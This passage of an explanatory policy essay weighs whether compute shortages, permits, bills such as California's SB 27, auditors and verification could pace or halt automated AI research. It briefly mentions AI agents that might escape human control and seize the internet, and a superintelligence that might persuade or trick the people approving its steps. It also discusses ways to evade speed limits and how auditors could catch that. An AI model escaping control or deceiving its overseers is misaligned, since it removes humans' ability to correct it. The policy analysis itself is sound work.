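These limits take effect at different speeds. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can rent chips almost immediately and buy them within about six months. A very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years to build, and a cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. The November rule could therefore deprive a Chinese developer of chips within months, while if an American state refuses a building permit today, the effect will mostly be felt in 2028 and later.

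Once new chips stop arriving, a company can make its next training run larger only by taking chips from other work. Suppose it has 100,000 chips for research and development, uses 10,000 of them for the final training run of its current model, and wants each year's run to use 2.5 times as many as the last. The next run takes 25,000 chips and leaves 75,000 for experiments and other research. The one after takes 62,500 and leaves 37,500. The third would need 156,250, more than the company has. It could protect its experiments by keeping its training runs the same size, but then it would immediately lose the benefit of larger runs.

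Revenue suffers later, because customers keep paying for the existing models. But the company can't serve many more customers, and its next model may not be good enough to attract new ones.

During a shortage of new chips, the company can still use better software to run more AI researchers on the chips it has already installed. The shortage directly limits progress that comes from larger training runs, but it limits the software loop only to the extent that AI researchers need more experiments or better algorithms need more scale.

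### How long would the delay be?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to answer this for METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves only through experiments, which also need compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

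growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

r is the return to research, and γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1 per cent more training compute. They estimate γ at about 0.45, so with the same algorithms, ten times as much training compute would make the time horizon nearly three times as long. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

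They applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, it arrives seven years later than the trend suggests.

The delays are this long because a lower growth rate adds to the delay every year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, estimates that AI would become able to do month-long tasks 4.8 years later if time horizons took twice as long to double, but only 0.6 years later if every model's time horizon were half as long as measured. A lasting shortage of electricity or chip factories would be closer to the first case, while an eight-week pause in Texas is closer to the second.

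Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, each trained in much the same way at several sizes. Time horizons rose with training compute roughly as the model requires, but the largest language models showed signs of levelling off. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer, and the ability to do week-long tasks, for instance, would arrive seven years late instead of two.

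So far, progress has been faster than the trend they started from. Time horizons doubled every seven months in their data, but have more recently doubled about every four. At that pace, the twelve-hour time horizon that Claude Opus 4.6 reached in early 2026 would grow to a working month of about 167 hours in mid-2027, before the compute slowdown is due to begin.

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of a slowdown is therefore untested, but the model behind it already looks too simple. In the model, progress speeds up only when compute grows faster or when the same compute starts to yield more progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. Faster growth in experimental compute might have contributed, but better training methods and AI's own help are more likely explanations, and the model leaves out AI's help. Whitfill and colleagues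 acknowledge this limitation. They assume that compute is the bottleneck, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone, and they expect the model to fail if one begins.

They also tried adding human researchers to the formula. Halving the growth of compute then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. To make up for the slower growth of compute, total research labour would have to grow roughly tenfold a year, instead of the 1.6-fold they assumed. Cotra thinks AI has already given Anthropic's researchers one boost of about that size, but AI would have to provide another every year to offset a lasting shortage of compute.

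*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how countries could verify limits on AI, uses a model in which AI's help matters much more. Research speed is proportional to the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. Research speed also rises tenfold as AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts in every field of science. In the paper's version, compute doubles every six months. The other two rows of this table follow from the same equations.

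| Research compute | Halfway there | Better than the best experts |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 15 months | 18 months |
| Doubles every year | 18 months | 22 months |
| Stops growing | 24 months | 32 months |

In this model, a complete freeze on new chips delays the outcome by 14 months but does not prevent it, and the second half of the progress still takes much less time than the first. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, by contrast, progress would fade if compute stopped growing. The tenfold gain is an assumption, so neither model shows what would happen, but together they show that the outcome depends heavily on whether better AI can make up for a lack of chips.

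The doubled gap between releases that Moonshot expects suggests its pace of research would halve. Under the square-root rule, that would be equivalent to losing three-quarters of its research compute.

### Preventing an explosion, or deciding who has one

If compute is the bottleneck, lasting limits on chips and electricity could prevent an explosion even if nobody intended that. Even if software progress could accelerate without more hardware, fewer chips would mean fewer automated researchers and experiments when AI took over the research, so the first gains would come more slowly. Permit requirements could also slow the later stages of a takeoff, when AI and robots would need land and electricity for new factories.

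However, a limit that applies in one place may leave the world's supply of computing power almost unchanged. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think chips could become scarcer than data centres in 2027 or 2028. If chipmakers are selling everything they can make, the chips meant for a cancelled data centre in Michigan go to another site, and those that a Chinese company can't rent in Malaysia go to one of its rivals. Local limits then mainly affect who has an intelligence explosion and where. If buildings and electricity are scarcer than chips, cancelling a data centre leaves chips unused and slows progress for everyone who planned to use them.

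The November rule fits the second description better. It could slow Moonshot a great deal without slowing Anthropic or OpenAI, and it could even help them by leaving more chips for American buyers. That is consistent with the rule's purpose, but it makes the rule a weak obstacle to an intelligence explosion in the United States.

The effect of these limits also depends on when AI takes over AI research. Barkin and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the capacity due in the 20 largest state markets in 2027 is already under construction. If AI takes over in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, American permit disputes will have come too late to make much difference. If Erdil's median date of 2040 is closer to the truth, governments have time to restrict power stations and chip factories for years, and the difference in growth could become very large.

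### Rules on using AI

Other rules limit what people can do with the results of AI research, but not the research itself. Regulators can require clinical trials before a company sells a drug that AI designed. States can refuse permits for driverless cars, and American lenders must give specific reasons when they turn someone down, which is hard if they can't explain a model's decision. An AI company could still use the same model to write training code.

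Such rules could still slow AI by reducing the money available for chips. Cunningham and colleagues warn that politics and regulation could substantially slow the use of AI even once it is technically able to drive an acceleration. In the earlier illustration of their economic loop, the total strength was 1.05, just enough for progress to keep accelerating, and spending revenue on compute and data contributed 0.45 of that. If rules in medicine, transport and finance meant that each improvement in AI raised revenue by a fifth less, that contribution would fall to 0.36 and the total to 0.96, and progress would no longer sustain its own acceleration.

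This matters only when the total is close to 1. If the software loop alone exceeds 1, a company can accelerate without selling anything to hospitals or banks. The effect would also be smaller if most new revenue came from less regulated work such as programming. Investors might cut spending early if they expected strict rules to last. But by mid-October 2026, companies had signed just under $1 trillion of binding data centre leases that year, so much of the construction would continue for some time.

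## Could governments pace or stop it deliberately?

Bostrom expected the effort going into an AI to grow during a takeoff, "at least in the absence of deliberate measures to prevent this". In the next chapter of *Superintelligence*, he wrote that a government would probably try to nationalise any project on its territory that seemed close to a takeoff, and that a powerful state might steal or destroy a foreign project. But he wasn't sure that governments would notice in time, because a small team might need only ordinary computers and could pass for a normal software project.

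The leading projects turned out to be easy to find because they belong to famous companies with enormous data centres. Governments have a much harder time telling how fast the research inside is going. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the automation of AI research will happen "almost entirely behind closed doors".

### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points out that their letter gave no specific evidence for its claims and could justify many different policies.

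Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further on 12 September, calling in an essay for a global slowdown in AI development, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). He warned that large numbers of AI agents might escape human control and seize the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman supported a voluntary slowdown.

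A general slowdown would also suit whichever company is ahead, so these statements are weak evidence that either company would accept a limit that hurt it more than its rivals. In January, in a passage that Axios quoted, Amodei had called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very hard to impose any restraint on it.

### Auditors, indicators and an off switch

Sixteen days after Amodei's essay, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* set out what governments could do. More than 20 researchers wrote it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). They list shortages of computing power, diminishing returns and slow training runs among the things that could prevent an explosion (Olson, 2026,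 *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*).

Their first proposal is to monitor the leading companies. Governments could place auditors inside them and require them to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their AI is improving, how they divide their research spending, and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. The spending figures would make it much easier to judge whether the feedback loop is close to sustaining itself.

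The main weakness of METR's assessment of Anthropic was that the company could remove the best evidence before publication. Auditors with legal powers would also avoid this problem, because they could pass that evidence to a regulator without revealing it to competitors.

The other proposals would let governments intervene through safety requirements that a company must meet to continue development, a speed limit on capability growth, and monitoring of the riskiest experiments, with the option to shut them down. Companies might also have to do this research on isolated networks. The researchers want governments to negotiate agreements to slow down if necessary, and to work out in advance how to verify them.

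### Bills that would restrict self-improvement

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September, unveiling a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban AI with certain "precursor" abilities, such as modifying its own functions. Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) that a bill in Britain also sought a ban.

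Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively self-improve until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Staff who disabled safeguards or off switches would face criminal penalties.

The effect of such a law would depend heavily on how it defined "recursively self-improve". If it covered any AI that helps to build AI, it would ban the coding assistants that every AI company uses. If it covered only AI that builds its successor with no human involvement, a company could comply by having one employee approve each step.

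President Trump, who would normally have to sign any federal bill, told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also called AI a race that the United States was winning.

California may act sooner. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that state legislators introduced several AI bills on 7 December, including one for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Another, SB 27, would slow self-improvement without banning it. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers can devote to it, and make them wait before using a new model to train others. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Senator Josh Becker, who is behind the bill, said it would apply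 to the five companies moving fastest.

### What would a speed limit measure?

A regulator could limit either the resources that go into research or the progress that comes out.

SB 27 mainly does the first. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent evaluators would check the reports.

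A fixed cap on research's share of computing power would have a limited effect. By Epoch AI's figures, research and development took about 60 per cent of what Anthropic spent in 2025 on computing for research and customers. A 40 per cent cap would force Anthropic to cut its research compute by a third, but if its total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, research compute would return to its old level in a little over five months. To hold research compute steady, the regulator would have to lower the cap by about a fifth every quarter. Even then, algorithms would still improve, so the same research compute would achieve more.

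A company could also get round the cap by relabelling its work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so it could count as either safety work or research. An AI agent writing training code for its own developer uses the same kind of chips as one writing code for a customer. A company could also sell a contractor access to its models and have the contractor do research for it. The evaluators would need to see what individual computing jobs were doing, because monthly totals could add up correctly and still be misleading.

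Limiting progress itself is closer to the real aim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reads SB 27 as potentially allowing limits on how fast capabilities advance, and even absolute limits on capabilities. If a regulator used an index like the ECI and set the limit at 15 points a year, roughly Anthropic's pace before late 2025, Anthropic would have to slow down by about half from its recent pace of about 29 points a year.

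But the regulator would need a reliable measurement. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so Anthropic could have been barely over the limit or at almost three times it. Sources can also disagree about whether there is a speed-up at all. IFP notes that in August 2026, Anthropic's own results suggested a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent results showed no recent acceleration. A regulator could choose the tests and scoring method in advance, which would settle arguments about compliance but not about whether the score measured the right thing.

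Companies could understate their progress in several ways. They could leave their best model out of the official tests, or test it with poor tools and too little computing time. They could also slow down on the skills in the index while still improving the skills that matter for AI research. The best safeguard would be to let the embedded auditors test any model that staff use for research, with the same tools and computing time that staff give it. That would make it hard to hide a strong model, though the auditors would still need tests that cover research skills well.

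### Can the law keep up?

Political institutions move slowly compared with AI, as Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In California, for example, the next legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. An ordinary bill passed that year takes effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house vote to make it urgent. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to take over AI research before January 2028.

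IFP proposes agreeing on conditional rules early. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and chips from that research to safety work or to useful applications of existing AI. People who disagree about whether an explosion is coming could still agree on what to do if it starts. However, someone has to notice that a company has crossed the threshold, and even quarterly reviews would be slow in a takeoff. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every month, it would rise eightfold between reviews.

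A software explosion would also make rules based on hardware less effective. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion, dangerous capabilities could emerge before the world is ready. Limits on new chips would not prevent that. Thresholds based on training compute would also become outdated. If efficiency triples each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take only about 4 × 10^24 in three years, far below the threshold in California's existing law.

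Even an explosion that needed no new chips would need a great many existing ones. Running a million AI researchers takes large data centres, which a government can find, inspect and, if necessary, cut off from power. This control would weaken as the explosion progressed, because after a thousandfold gain in efficiency, work that once needed 100,000 chips could run on 100. Physical control would therefore work best at the start, when governments would have the least evidence that an explosion was under way.

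### Rivals and verification

If a country that is six months ahead in AI halves its pace while its rival carries on as before, the rival catches up in a year. If the lead is only three months, the rival catches up in six. A country can therefore slow down alone only if it is ahead, and only until its rival catches up. This is why IFP, which wants the government to prepare for slowing down, also wants the United States to extend its lead with tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft. The two aims could conflict, because a rival that believes the United States is trying to get permanently ahead has less reason to accept limits on its own research.

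A longer slowdown would require an agreement that each side could verify. One task for inspectors would be to find out what known chips are doing. Suppose a company had to record every computing job it ran, and inspectors re-ran a random 1 per cent of those jobs to check the records. If the company disguised 300 research jobs as customer work, the inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. A single very large disguised job would probably escape the random check, so inspectors would have to check the largest jobs individually. They would also need a way to examine jobs without learning commercial or military secrets, which is a hard technical problem.

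The second job is to find undeclared chips. Inspectors could look for them through sales records, electricity use and ordinary spying. IFP proposes that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's help.

For the first job, IFP recommends a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes, test them on real hardware and construct one fully verifiable data centre. The research organisation RAND also recommends developing technology to verify possible agreements, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. These recommendations imply that reliable tools aren't ready yet. Governments could use simpler measures, such as counting chips and posting inspectors at data centres, but these would enforce a complete shutdown better than a limit on one kind of research. An inspector can easily tell whether a building is drawing power, but not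 whether the AI agents inside are working for customers or doing the restricted research.

### Would a pause build up unused chips?

If governments halted AI research but companies kept buying chips, the research would restart with far more computing power than before. Progress could then be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had paused. This is a version of Bostrom's hardware overhang.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Assume that AI is two years away from some dangerous level, that computing power grows 2.5-fold a year with or without a pause, and that research speed rises with the square root of computing power.

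| Length of pause | Time from restart to the dangerous level | Overall delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | None |
| 6 months | 21 months | 3 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 12 months | 12 months |
| 4 years | 6 months | 30 months |

A two-year pause delays the dangerous level by only one year, and it halves the time between the restart and that level. If most useful safety work has to wait until AI is close to the dangerous level, this could be a bad trade. (AI's own help with research doesn't change these results, provided that the unpaused project would still take two years and AI's help depends only on how advanced it is.)

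However, the pause never makes AI reach the dangerous level sooner. It gives people more time to prepare, so whether it helps depends on how much they can achieve in that time with existing AI. Little extra hardware accumulates during a short pause, since two months of growth at this rate adds only about a sixth to the stock of chips.

Governments could also reduce the overhang directly by stopping the growth of computing power along with the research. A two-year pause would then delay the dangerous level by the full two years, but it would be much more expensive because it would also affect people who use existing AI. Alternatively, governments could keep a speed limit after the pause so that companies couldn't use all of the new chips for research at once. Both measures need lasting enforcement, and a government that gave up halfway could leave the overhang in place with no limit on its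 use.

IFP proposes moving chips from research to serving customers. This would put the chips to good use during a slowdown, but the customers' payments would help companies buy more chips, and companies can quickly switch them all back to research.

An overhang can also form without a pause. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that one may already be forming, because companies are opening data centres of unprecedented size just as they begin to automate research.

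### The case against restriction

The most obvious drawback of delay is that people who could have benefited from better AI will not get it in time. GovAI's paper accepts that an intelligence explosion could bring forward breakthroughs in science and industry, and IFP mentions economic growth and cures for diseases. If AI would eventually cure a disease that kills a million people a year, each year of delay means a million more deaths.

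In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers what would be best for people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without superintelligence everyone alive today will eventually die of ageing or disease. Under many of his assumptions, even a high risk of catastrophe is worth accepting. He finds that the best plan is often to develop the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

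This conclusion depends on counting only people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction. Bostrom's plan also works only if developers can stop at the right moment, which would be difficult if the last stage took only weeks. So even his case for moving quickly supports preparing ways to pause.

A second objection is that restrictions could concentrate power. A government able to inspect every AI company and halt any experiment would also be well placed to take one over, as Bostrom expected governments to want to do. IFP warns against creating a regulatory system that officials are likely to misuse. But leaving companies alone could also concentrate power, because if automated research put one company far ahead, its leaders could gain a great deal of economic or political power. Rules that delay the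 release of new models but let companies use them internally might make this worse by widening the gap between what the company has and what the public can use.

Rules could also come too early. If the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, a strict limit would sacrifice benefits to prevent something that wasn't going to happen. IFP therefore prefers measures that would be useful anyway, such as better reporting, stronger cybersecurity and a larger budget for the government's AI testing centre. Mowshowitz disagrees about the urgency because full self-improvement might be less than a year away. For that reason, Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 despite the risk of bad implementation, but would not have endorsed a similar bill a year earlier.

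*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues for restricting what AI systems can do and find out instead of how intelligent they become. In Luuk's simulations, AI agents made progress by testing hypotheses. An agent that usually picked the best hypothesis finished 8.6 times as fast as one that rarely did, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps required a slow approval. The advantage shrank because greater intelligence could not shorten the wait for approval.

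The simulations assumed that the agents couldn't avoid the approvals, but a real superintelligence might persuade or trick the people in charge. Luuk also acknowledges that these restrictions are weaker in purely digital work, where tests are quick. AI research is mostly digital, so slow approvals for laboratory experiments or factory equipment might limit what a superintelligence could do in the world without preventing companies from creating one.
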